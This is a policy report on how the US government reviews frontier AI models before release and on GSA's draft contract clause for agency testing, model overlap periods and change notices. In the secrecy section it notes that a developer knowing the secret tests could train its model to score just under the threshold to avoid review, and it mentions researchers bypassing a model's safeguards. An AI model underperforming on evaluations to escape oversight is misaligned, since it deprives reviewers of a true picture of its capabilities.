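According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The definition could be wider than the one in the order, since a model might pose a national security risk unrelated to hacking. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

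During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a serious restriction, because developers often use a new model internally before selling it. But the order requires protection against insider risk when the government has access, so the limit could just as well apply to government employees.

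The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan observed that this excludes the models Washington worries about most, those from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were unlikely to volunteer for an American review anyway, and the NSA can download their models on the day they come out. The exclusion matters more for American open-weight developers. A month's warning would help defenders more with an open-weight model than with a closed one, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

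The NSA wants broader access than the framework covers. Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said at a conference in late August that "we want access to all the models". DiMolfetta pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, installing it on government computers or using it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba was partly speaking as a customer, since he also talked about how the NSA uses AI. His remark does not show that developers had agreed to hand over every unreleased model.

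It also did not show that the programme was fully running. By December, VandeHei was reporting that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei did not name the models or connect these decisions to the framework, so it is hard to tell how much of this scrutiny follows the procedure in the order.

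### The dispute over secrecy

The government has said little publicly about why it is keeping the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. When Axios asked about this in August, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. It sought the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing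 Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld 60 pages in full, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", Bot Mutiny reported in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

The government cited three exemptions for that document, which protect classified national security information, information that another statute keeps confidential, and privileged internal communications such as policy deliberations. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The third fits drafts and legal advice better than finished rules that officials have reviewed with companies.

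The argument for keeping the tests themselves secret is stronger. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score just under the threshold and avoid review. Foreign hackers could learn which abilities American officials fear most. Publishing how a developer applies, how long a review may last or how officials must protect a model creates neither danger. Critics mostly accept this distinction. In a September 9 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, and more than two dozen other organizations agreed that the government might need to withhold parts of the framework, but they still wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity.

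Critics of the secret review rules also argued that secrecy favours the largest developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the companies at the August meeting could start planning around the final version. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A company that was not briefed has to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms it has not read. Some open-source developers also told Fortune or its sources that they worried customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

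Being left out also has an advantage, because a company with less advanced models would probably not be covered and could release them without waiting for a review, which may help it catch up. The review burdens the same large developers that the critics say it favours. So far the critics have better evidence about who attended the meetings than about any effect on sales. Their concern would be much more serious if purchasing agencies treated participation as a mark of quality, as Steptoe's prediction about faster procurement implies they might.

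Secrecy also makes it hard to check the government's work. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are good or relevant. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing frontier AI. That would keep the agency that hopes to use the models from deciding which ones are dangerous, but it would not make classified tests public.

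### Outside assessors and published criteria

In October, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a more limited change in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Liu's main objection is that the NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it. If the tests are badly designed, nobody outside has the access and expertise to notice.

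Liu wants the Department of War to use federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These are independent organizations that do long-term research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, much as they do under FedRAMP after an outside assessor examines a cloud service.

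Having the centres check the results would probably catch some technical mistakes. But the centres are less independent of the government than of the developers, because several of those Liu names depend for much of their work on the Department of War, which includes the NSA. Liu considers the extra time needed for the check manageable, but a centre that took ten days would use up a third of the longest access period the order allows.

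Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so that a power company or a hospital network could see whether it qualifies. NIST could publish them without revealing any test questions. The criteria could also make the order more useful to government buyers if they covered civilian agencies that run important systems. Those agencies could then receive a covered model along with the other partners and start acceptance testing before public release.

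## The case for an overlap period, and contractors' objections

Most civilian agencies probably won't see a model before its release, so they have to test it afterwards, preferably while the old version is still running. GSA's draft contract clause, 552.239-7001, would let them do this. Contractors have objected to much of the clause since GSA released it on March 6, but they have said little against the overlap period. They mainly object to the duty to warn agencies of changes, the government's undisclosed tests and the requirement to bind their suppliers.

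### Comparing two versions on the same work

Suppose a benefits office has 200 old claims whose correct answers its staff have already agreed on. It gives all 200 to the old and new versions of a model, with the same instructions. The old version gets 180 right and the new one gets 184, so the new one looks slightly better. Because both versions worked on the same claims, the office can also see which claims they answered differently.

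| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

The new version corrected 14 of the old version's mistakes but made 10 new ones. This is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of those 24 claims would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur about 54% of the time.

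The office may learn more by sorting the mistakes by type of claim. Suppose 40 of the claims are for survivors' benefits, and the new version made nine new mistakes on them and corrected only one. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time. This is still not proof, because anyone who checks enough categories will eventually find a split like this by chance. But the staff can now run another 50 survivors' claims through both versions. If the new version does worse again, the office can keep using the old version for survivors' claims while the vendor works on a fix.

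An office could do some of this without an overlap by saving the old version's answers in advance. That would work for the first 200 claims but not for the extra 50, because nobody knew they were needed until the new version had failed. With only saved answers, the office also could not switch back to the old version.

But the overlap only postpones the old version's retirement. The March draft gives an agency no right to extend it, so the vendor could withdraw the old version after 30 days even if the new one had failed every test. The agency would at least have some time to look for an alternative. Holland & Knight (2026) described these terms as aimed at preventing vendor lock-in. The draft would also require contractors to let agencies export their data in formats that another vendor's system can read.

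### The March draft

The first draft was meant for GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts that agencies use to order commercial products. GSA wanted contractors to use reasonable effort to provide "comprehensive concurrent access to any successor model", along with its documentation. "Comprehensive" presumably means the agency could try the new version with its own documents and databases, not just in a demonstration. The draft does not specify who would pay for the extra use or how much computing capacity the vendor would have to reserve for it.

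An overlap doesn't help when a vendor changes a model's filters or standing instructions without replacing the model, because there is no successor to compare. The draft therefore required a contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias or weakened guardrails, performance or truthfulness. The notice had to explain the purpose of the change, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations the contractor had found. Because the seven days would start only when the contractor identified such a change, an agency could use a weakened model for weeks before anyone had to report it. A contractor that never checked for these changes might never have to report them.

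The right to run benchmarks would let an agency check the production system itself. The benefits office could run its 200 claims through the system every week and would probably notice a large drop in accuracy, whether or not the vendor had announced a change. It could then stop using the system until the vendor dealt with the problem.

An agency and a contractor could also agree to change the overlap in an individual order. An agency with a critical system might negotiate a 90-day overlap, while a contractor might offer a lower price for no overlap. The two sides could not change the benchmark provisions in this way.

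### The June revision

Industry criticism slowed the first draft of GSA's AI clause. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA had postponed the clause to a later Schedule update and extended the comment period to April 3. On June 17, GSA published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register.

The new draft applies only when a large language model processes government data. It exempts models embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and models that are incidental to the purchase. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* pointed out that the draft is broader in another respect, because it would cover all GSA contracts that meet this test, not just those on the Schedule.

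| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Reasonable effort to provide both versions for 30 days (major) or 15 days (minor) | The same periods, with "reasonable efforts" |
| Notice before a planned change | 30 days, for changes to suppliers or to the contractor's disclosures about its AI systems | 30 days, for adding, replacing or materially changing a model or supplier, among other changes |
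| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days of identifying it |
| Government benchmarks | No duty to disclose them | No duty to disclose them unless the government uses them to terminate a contract |
| Contractor's responsibility for suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Must use due diligence in choosing and overseeing them |

The law firm PilieroMazza called the revised overlap duty "far less burdensome than the prior version", which appears to be a mistake. The firm describes the revised duty as reasonable efforts to provide 30 or 15 days of overlap, but the March draft had the same periods and almost the same wording. Summaries of the March draft may have caused the confusion. For example, Holland & Knight wrote that contractors "must" provide both versions and left out the words "reasonable effort". PilieroMazza also refers to the earlier version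 as a January draft, so it may have had a different text in mind.

The duty to give notice of changes became heavier. In March, the 30-day notice mostly concerned suppliers. The June text, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes, explicitly adds the models themselves. The seven-day notice would also cover any change that "degrades performance or truthfulness of outputs", which, read literally, includes small losses.

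The notice and the overlap can run at the same time. Suppose a vendor wants to replace a model on September 1. It would have to notify the agency by August 2. If the successor is a major version, the vendor should also make it available by that date, but it could hold back a minor version until August 17. The vendor must give notice but only has to make reasonable efforts to provide the overlap, so an agency might learn of a replacement that it has no chance to try beforehand.

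In August the clause was still a proposal. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) set no effective date and said the agency wanted comments before choosing a next step. That step might be a formal rulemaking or a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from its standing procurement rules without first rewriting them. Comments closed on August 3. The next day, *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026), from the Professional Services Council, which represents more than 400 government contractors, praised GSA for listening and said the council was still working "towards the final rule". It is unclear whether GSA has adopted the clause since then.

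### Major and minor versions

Both drafts give agencies twice as long to test a major version as a minor one, but the March draft defines neither term. In the earlier example, the office has 400 answers to mark, 200 from each version. If its staff can mark 20 a day, the work takes 20 working days, or four weeks. They could finish during the overlap for a major version but would mark only about half the answers if the vendor called the same model minor.

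Some products make the distinction even harder to apply. A developer may identify versions by date or give each one a new name. It may also keep the same main version number when it replaces a large model with a smaller, cheaper one that it trained separately. The office would want the full 30 days for that change, but a contractor could reasonably believe it owed only 15.

The uncertainty is a problem for contractors too. Under the June draft, they would have to notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of any known failure to comply with the clause. A contractor that allowed 15 days for a model the agency considered major might not know it had a failure to report.

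The June draft defines a "material change" as any change that might affect a contract's security, trustworthiness or "operational integrity". This definition usefully depends on a change's effects rather than its version number. But it determines when a contractor must give notice, not how long the overlap lasts, and it is too broad to use for setting the overlap. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, objected that any software change could affect security or performance. It proposed covering only changes that are "likely" to have such an effect, after weighing the importance of the system against the risk.

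GSA could avoid the problem by giving agencies a 30-day overlap whenever the underlying model changes, whatever the vendor calls the change. But a vendor that replaced its model every month would then have to pay to keep two versions running for government customers almost all the time. GSA could also leave the decision to each agency, since the March draft lets the parties to an order revise the overlap. An agency that wanted a stricter definition would then need the contractor's consent.

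### Contractors' lack of leverage

A company that resells a hosted model cannot keep the old version running, because only the developer or the cloud company that hosts the model can do that. GSA tried to deal with this through flowdown, the prime contractor's duty to pass requirements on to its suppliers. The June draft has separate flowdown terms for the model's developer, the operator of the system, the integrator that configures it and the service provider. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned that these terms would reach companies that had not signed the government contract.

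The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, argued that this should be called "flow up". A subcontractor hired for a government project expects to accept government terms, but a model developer usually sells the same service to thousands of customers and may not know that one of them has a federal contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, said the major developers will not negotiate their standard terms. It had raised the same problem in April in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (Coalition for Government Procurement, 2026). Small contractors have even less bargaining power. The Association for Competitive Technology said its typical member has fewer than 10 developers and no in-house lawyer.

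The June draft partly meets this objection. A contractor would no longer be responsible for everything its suppliers did, but it would have to use due diligence. It could show this either by including the terms in its supplier contracts or by getting each supplier to attest in writing that the supplier had implemented them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that developers do not write attestations for individual contracts either.

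The leverage argument is weaker against the overlap period, because a contractor would only have to make reasonable efforts to provide one. The Coalition even asked GSA to apply the same standard to the notice requirements. But that standard also weakens the agency's position. If a reseller asks the developer to keep the old version available and the developer refuses, the reseller has probably met the standard, and the agency gets no overlap.

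The Business Software Alliance wants GSA to limit the clause to model developers and drop mandatory flowdown. Each proposal is reasonable on its own, but adopting both would leave a gap. When an agency bought through a reseller, the reseller would be exempt because it had not developed the model, and the developer would have no contract with the government, so neither would owe the agency an overlap period. The alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, which can make the promises that resellers cannot.

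The alliance also wants attestations to include documents that suppliers already have, such as FedRAMP packages and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls. This would save a lot of security paperwork, but agencies would not learn from these documents how long they could keep using the old model.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement made a more promising suggestion, which is for GSA itself to negotiate government terms with each frontier developer and publish a list of developers that contractors could use. GSA buys for much of the government, so it has far more bargaining power than any single reseller, and it would have to secure the overlap period only once from each developer. But contractors might stick to the list, which would make it harder for a new developer to find government customers.

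Open-weight models need different treatment. The Professional Services Council's August comments, summarized in *PSC Comments on GSA's Revised Draft GSAR Clause on LLM Data Safeguarding* (2026), called flowdown to the developers of these models unworkable. The Association for Competitive Technology explained that such developers typically publish their work "as-is" and disclaim responsibility for how others use it, so there is no negotiation in which to add terms. GSA could exempt them without weakening the overlap, because a contractor that hosts an open-weight model has its own copy and can run the old version alongside the new one for as long as it likes.

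### Finding out about changes

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement told GSA that a prime contractor, such as a reseller, will often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes, which may happen on the day the change takes effect. By then, the contractor would have missed a 30-day deadline for warning the agency. The Coalition therefore wants contractors to have to report only changes they know about or could reasonably discover from what the developer discloses.

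Penalizing a contractor for not reporting something it could not have known would be unfair. But under the Coalition's wording, an agency might get no more warning than anyone who reads the developer's website. The benefits office would learn of the new version when it arrived. The flowdown terms were supposed to prevent this by requiring the developer to give notice as well, so the dispute over notice depends on the dispute over leverage.

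The Business Software Alliance also objected that vendors update AI services continuously and may need to fix a security flaw at once. A 30-day wait would leave government systems exposed to a known danger. That would be a serious defect, but the June draft seems to allow for emergencies. The 30-day notice applies only to "planned" changes, and a separate paragraph covers changes that a contractor makes without sufficient notice, including for security or service emergencies.

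The Association for Competitive Technology objected that, because of the position of the word "or", that paragraph could be read as requiring a report on any unannounced change, however trivial. A modern service may change hundreds or thousands of times a day, often automatically, and a contracting officer who received a report on each change would have little hope of finding the important ones. The association suggested limiting the paragraph to material changes and emergencies, which would still give agencies the reports they need.

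The Business Software Alliance would go further and define a material change as one that *adversely* affects security, data handling or functions the customer relies on, excluding "performance improvements". Vendors present nearly every new model as an improvement, and the vendor in the example above could reasonably have done so, since the new version got four more claims right. The office would then have received no notice, even though the new model was worse at survivors' benefits. An agency needs to know about a new model before anyone can tell whether it is an improvement for that agency's work.

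The notice requirement also conflicts with FedRAMP, which GSA runs. FedRAMP's new rules generally let a provider add a model to an approved service and notify agencies within 10 business days afterwards, while the June clause would require notice 30 calendar days in advance. A provider could comply with both by following the stricter rule, but its government customers would then get new models a month after it gave notice, possibly long after everyone else. It might instead build a separate government version, a practice FedRAMP is trying to end.

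GSA could remove much of the conflict by treating additions and replacements differently. When a provider adds a new model and keeps the old one, the agency loses nothing and can begin testing at once. It needs a month's notice only before the provider removes the old model. The June draft requires the same notice for additions and replacements.

### Undisclosed benchmarks

Contractors also object to being judged by tests they cannot see. The June draft would let the government keep its benchmark data and methods secret unless it used them to terminate a contract for breaking the "Unbiased AI Principles", which require models to be truthful and politically neutral. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that a company could work hard to comply and still lose its contract because an official interpreted neutrality differently. Agencies might also interpret it differently from one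 another. The association expects companies to raise their prices to cover this risk, and some small firms to stop bidding.

PilieroMazza noted one improvement in the June draft, a requirement that the government give a contractor enough information to fix an alleged performance problem. The association says this information would come too late, since the government may already be seeking termination. It accepts the government's reason for keeping the exact test questions secret but asks for a general description of what the tests measure, to be fixed when the contract is signed.

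This is a good compromise for tests of political neutrality, where people disagree about the right answer. Secrecy is much less of a problem in ordinary acceptance testing. The benefits office can tell a vendor that it wants accurate decisions on survivors' claims without sharing its 200 test cases, which contain personal information anyway. The vendor already knows broadly what a correct answer looks like. But the two kinds of testing overlap, because an invented fact in a claim summary is an error in the office's work and may also break the principle of truthfulness.

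The Business Software Alliance would prefer that the government use public or widely accepted tests instead of its own. It also wants agencies to give notice of their tests and limit how often they run them, and it says many contractors cannot yet supply the automated testing tools the clause requires. Public benchmarks would make results easier to compare between vendors. But developers may have trained their models on the questions, and no public benchmark includes a particular office's instructions and databases. Limiting how often agencies test would also make unannounced changes harder to catch. If the benefits office could test only twice a year, a fault might affect its work for six months before a test revealed it.

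The Association for Competitive Technology found another drafting problem that could reduce testing before a model is released. The June draft includes "testing" among the activities that make a company an LLM developer. Read literally, that definition could cover an outside security researcher or a volunteer who tries an early version, and that person would then have to accept the developer's obligations. GSA probably did not intend this. The association proposes exempting people who test models that do not handle government data.

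### Commercial terms and the White House guidance

The Business Software Alliance argues that the clause undermines the preference in federal law for commercial products. It cites a statute and an executive order that favour buying these products on terms consistent with normal commercial practice, whereas the clause would override any conflicting term in a contractor's commercial agreements. The alliance warns that if the government insists on enough special terms, vendors will have to make a separate product for it, and agencies will lose access to some of the best models.

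This argument is weaker against the overlap than against most of the clause. The statute, as the alliance describes it, still allows terms that fit standard commercial practice. Developers often sell an old and a new version side by side, so a reasonable effort to provide both for 30 days is not a large departure from that practice. Individual written notice to every contracting officer is much less common. None of the three associations (the alliance, the Coalition and the Association for Competitive Technology) singled out the overlap for criticism in their comments on the June draft.

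The alliance also identified a legal complication for military purchases. Congress has barred the Department of War from requiring contractors to pass a clause on to subcontractors that supply commercial products, unless the clause appears on a list in the department's procurement rules. The ban does not bind GSA, and it takes effect only after the department publishes the list. But military offices place many orders through GSA contracts. If the department left the AI clause off its list, a contractor might have to pass the terms on to subcontractors for a civilian order but not for a military order under the same contract. The prime contractor would apparently still owe the overlap, though this might be of little use if the developer had not promised to provide it.

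Three senators made a similar point about contractors' liability in a June 11 letter to GSA. They wrote six days before GSA published the revision, so they could not consider its lighter due-diligence standard.

The trade groups also want to widen the exemption for commercial products. The Business Software Alliance would exempt models embedded in any commercial product or service, including a software application or cloud service. Agencies get most of their models this way, so the overlap could cover very few of them. Even GSA's narrower wording could exempt a widely used model. The Association for Competitive Technology observed that ChatGPT might become so widespread that it counts as a "common commercial product". A specialized medical model from a small company would then have to meet the requirements while ChatGPT would not, and agencies would have no right to an overlap for one of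 the models they use most.

Both sides can find support in memorandum M-25-22, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) April 2025 guidance on buying AI. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* found the March draft's ban on training models with government data consistent with the memo. The Professional Services Council's *PSC Urges Alignment with Commercial Practices in GSA’s Draft AI Terms* (2026) called the draft misaligned with recent federal policy, including OMB's guidance on AI. The Business Software Alliance noted that the memo excludes common commercial products more broadly than GSA's clause does and tells agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate.

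A vendor's tests can reasonably replace an agency's for general questions, such as whether a model writes good English. They are a poor substitute for testing whether the model works with the agency's own files, which the vendor normally cannot see. The March draft would in any case have given agencies both the vendor's existing documentation and results from the agencies' own benchmarks.

The memo also requires agencies to state "clear and specific requirements" that make it easy for vendors to offer advanced AI. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement cited this passage to GSA in arguing that the agency had not made clear which contracts the clause covers. The requirement also applies to the overlap, since a vendor cannot plan when to retire an old model without knowing whether GSA considers the new one major or minor.

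## Do the deadlines leave enough time for testing?

Thirty days is long enough to add a new version of a model to a cloud service that agencies already use, which OpenAI did in one day with GPT-5.6. But thirty days is far too short to authorize a new system, which still takes the military services months. For cases between these two, whether the deadline leaves enough time depends on how long an agency needs to test the model on its own work, and agencies publish almost nothing about that.

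### How long authorization takes

According to GSA (2025), the average FedRAMP authorization took more than a year in mid-2024 and about five weeks by August 2025. By then, FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations in the fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total. FedTech (2026) credited automation and simpler reviews for the speedup.

The five weeks probably cover only the last stage, because FedRAMP (2025) said it had cut "final review time" to under 30 days. Before that review, an independent assessor has to examine the service. Lazarus Alliance, an assessment firm, reported in its *2026 FedRAMP Assessment* that this took a median of 42 business days from the first meeting to the draft report, based on only 12 of its own cases. If the assessment and the final review run one after the other, a new service needs about three months, plus the company's preparation time.

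A vendor with an authorized service avoids most of this, but until this year it still needed permission to add a model. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the guidance for the old procedure, required the vendor to meet the agency's authorizing official, write a request and engage an assessor. The official approved the assessor's test plan, the vendor made the change, the assessor tested it, and the official then decided whether to accept the result. Ignyte, which sells compliance software, estimated that a request could take three to four months. FedRAMP called the old procedure a "devastating bottleneck" when it proposed the new rules.

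Providers that adopt the new rules normally don't have this wait or need the official's decision on each change, but FedRAMP's proposal still expected them to work with assessors to verify the outcome.

These reforms do not shorten the military's own authorizations, which Courtney estimates take at least three months. An Army office may need more than one because each setting needs a separate assessment. For example, permission to run a model on the Army's main network does not cover devices in the field.

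### How long evaluations and acceptance tests take

Government evaluators have worked within 30 days in the two recent cases with known dates. With GPT-5.6, they had about two weeks between the start of the limited preview and the broad release on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), plus any access before the preview.

The other case is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one of the models placed under export controls on June 12. The Commerce Department imposed the controls after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said that officials had spent the past few weeks analysing the model with Anthropic, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic restored access on July 1, which was 19 days after the controls began.

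Both reviews took place while a developer was waiting to sell a finished product. The dates don't show whether officials stopped testing because they had run every test they wanted or because the developer and its customers would not wait much longer.

There is only indirect evidence of how long acceptance testing takes. Kelley reported that the Department of Health and Human Services gave its staff GPT-5.6 in late July, two or three weeks after federal customers could first get it. It is unclear how much of that time the department spent on testing. On GenAI.mil, people used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in preview for several weeks before its general release there, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The imaginary benefits office, which had 400 answers to mark by hand, needed four weeks. A few weeks therefore seems a reasonable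 guess for ordinary office work.

### Delays for recent models

How long an agency waits for a new model depends heavily on where it buys it. GPT-5.6 reached federal customers of ChatGPT Enterprise on July 10. Customers of Amazon's government cloud, AWS GovCloud, waited until August 24 for two of the model's three versions, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). All three versions reached Microsoft's government cloud on September 9, according to Microsoft's *Azure Government* blog.

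Amazon keeps a dated list of commercial releases of Anthropic's Claude models. The matching government release dates come from AWS (2025) for Sonnet 4.5, an AWS newsletter (2026) for Opus 4.8, AWSInsider's *Release Radar* (2026) for Sonnet 5, and a September AWS notice (2026) for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Government service | Public release | Available to agencies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AWS GovCloud | September 29, 2025 | November 10, 2025 | 42 days |
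| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GenAI.mil | February 2026 | Late April 2026 | About 8 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AWS GovCloud | May 28, 2026 | June 16–30, 2026 | 19–33 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | AWS GovCloud | June 30, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.6 | ChatGPT Enterprise | July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | 1 day |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | AWS GovCloud | July 9, 2026 | August 24, 2026 | 46 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Azure Government | July 9, 2026 | September 9, 2026 | 62 days |
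| Claude Fable 5.1 | AWS GovCloud | September 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | None |

Three of the eight delays are under 30 days, four are over, and the one for Opus 4.8 could be either. These models all have public dates and are not a representative sample. Still, the wait for Claude models on AWS GovCloud fell from six weeks to nothing in less than a year, so a month is achievable for a vendor and a cloud company that prepare in advance.

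Google's case is less encouraging for the Department of War. The 30-day target was meant for GenAI.mil, but Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, said users there were getting Gemini 3.1 Pro "only eight weeks" after commercial customers, nearly twice as long as the target allows. She said Google is faster than its competitors because it serves government from its commercial cloud, with software separating the two, instead of from separate data centres.

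A model can also be in the government cloud before every agency may use it, because security authorization is a separate step. The AWS newsletter announced authorizations for a group of models separately from the arrival of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 came with extra rules on data retention and access. GPT-5.4 reached AWS GovCloud on June 3, according to AWS (2026), but GenAI.mil did not offer it to users until August 31. Vincent reported that GPT-5.6 Terra, which was already 53 days old, would follow "soon".

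The delays leave customers less time for their own tests. An agency on AWS GovCloud could not start testing Claude Sonnet 5 until day 23, which left a week before a 30-day deadline. The delays are not evidence of how much testing anyone did, since a cloud company may have been short of chips or engineers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer releases a new version every 60 days, and an agency needs 45 days to test and approve each one. If the agency starts on the day of release, it can use the newest version for only the last 15 days of each cycle, or 25% of the time. If it starts 30 days before release, it finishes 15 days after release and can use the newest version for 45 days of each cycle, or 75% of the time.

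The agency might have to repeat some of the early work because the developer can still change the model. Repeating a fraction *r* of that work adds 30*r* days, so the total delay after release is 15 + 30*r* days. The agency misses a 30-day deadline if it has to repeat more than half of the early work.

| Early work repeated (*r*) | Delay after release | Time on the newest version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 75% |
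| One quarter | 22.5 days | 62.5% |
| One half | 30 days | 50% |
| Three quarters | 37.5 days | 37.5% |
| All | 45 days | 25% |

All four inputs are assumptions, some better supported than others. The 60-day cycle is realistic for a single line of models. Anthropic released six versions of Claude Opus between November 24, 2025 and September 22, 2026, or about one every 60 days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 after 56 days, going by the September 3 date on Microsoft's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). But an agency that uses the whole Claude family faces a much faster cycle. Amazon's list has eight new Claude models between May 28 and October 7, or one every 19 days on average.

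The 45-day deadline is harder to justify. It is close to the delays of 42 and 46 days on AWS GovCloud, but the agency's own tests would add to those delays. It is also half as long as the shortest usual military authorization. An agency that needed 90 days and started 30 days before release would finish 60 days after it, just as the next version came out, so it would never run the newest version. Something similar happened on Azure Government, where GPT-5.6 arrived six days after Microsoft's commercial customers got GPT-6 Astra.

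The 30-day head start is the most optimistic assumption. The June order provides it only for government evaluators, so a purchasing agency would have to negotiate its own early access and a secure place to run the tests. Without that, the example stays at 25%, however much testing the NSA does. No published measurement of *r* has turned up, so an agency that promises to meet the deadline by starting early would have to guess its value.

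An agency that runs the previous version for three quarters of the time still has a model that was the newest available two months earlier, which is good enough for most office work. The delay is a bigger problem for cyber defence, where an attacker may already have the new version.

### How many testers there are

The example also gives a rough workload. If all 45 days are work, one team can keep up with one vendor. If the team starts early and repeats half of the early work, it is busy for the full 60 days. GenAI.mil has models from three vendors, which at the same pace would create 135 days of work every 60 days, enough for more than two teams even if no tests were repeated. The workload is smaller if part of the 45 days is spent waiting for signatures.

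Releases also come close together. AWS GovCloud added four models from three developers in nine days: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on August 24, Grok 4.6 on August 28 (AWS, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. An agency that wanted to compare all four within 30 days would have needed to run most of the tests at once, relying on the same staff to judge whether the answers were correct.

The Pentagon's operational test office has fewer people to oversee testing than it had two years ago. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. The office mostly oversees tests of weapons and other major systems and would not check every chatbot update, so the cut matters more for AI in combat systems.

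CAISI's current headcount does not appear to be public, but its output gives some idea of its capacity. It had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements with developers in August 2024. Anthropic alone was releasing nearly two models a month over the summer, and four other developers now have agreements with CAISI. Its staff therefore have to choose which models to evaluate, though they do not need to examine every small, cheap one.

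FedRAMP's authorizations sped up while it lost 50 staff and half of its $22 million budget, according to GovWhitePapers, a site that distributes papers on government technology. This is some evidence that automation can replace staff in reviewing security controls. It is weaker evidence that automation can replace staff in testing a model's answers, because someone still has to decide what counts as a good summary of a benefit claim.

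### Reusing another office's authorization

The easiest way for an office to save time is to accept work that another office has already done. GovCIO Media reported that Hegseth asked in his memorandum for rapid "reciprocity", which means one part of the department accepts an authorization to operate issued by another. FedRAMP applies the same idea to cloud security across the civilian government.

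Reuse works well for a service's security controls, which do not change from one office to the next, but less well for the model's performance. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force system that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again and would not even be required to read the Air Force's results. Each military branch sets its own rules on how many test cases are enough, which statistical methods are acceptable and which attacks to simulate.

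Courtney would like a standard file of evidence to accompany every model that moves between services. The file would include the origin of the model's training data, the software the model depends on, the results of simulated attacks and the government's rights to use the model. This would cut a lot of duplication. But developers of closed models may not want to supply all of it, and Courtney expects the services to resist giving up their independent testing authority. He suggests that a joint certification board lose its powers if it misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

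The Navy would still need to test the system on turbines, because engines and turbines can fail in different ways. Reuse can also pass on gaps in the original tests. The department's testing manual does not make simulated attacks a formal stage of testing a model, so a second office could accept an earlier approval of a system that nobody had tried to trick.

### Automated and continuous tests

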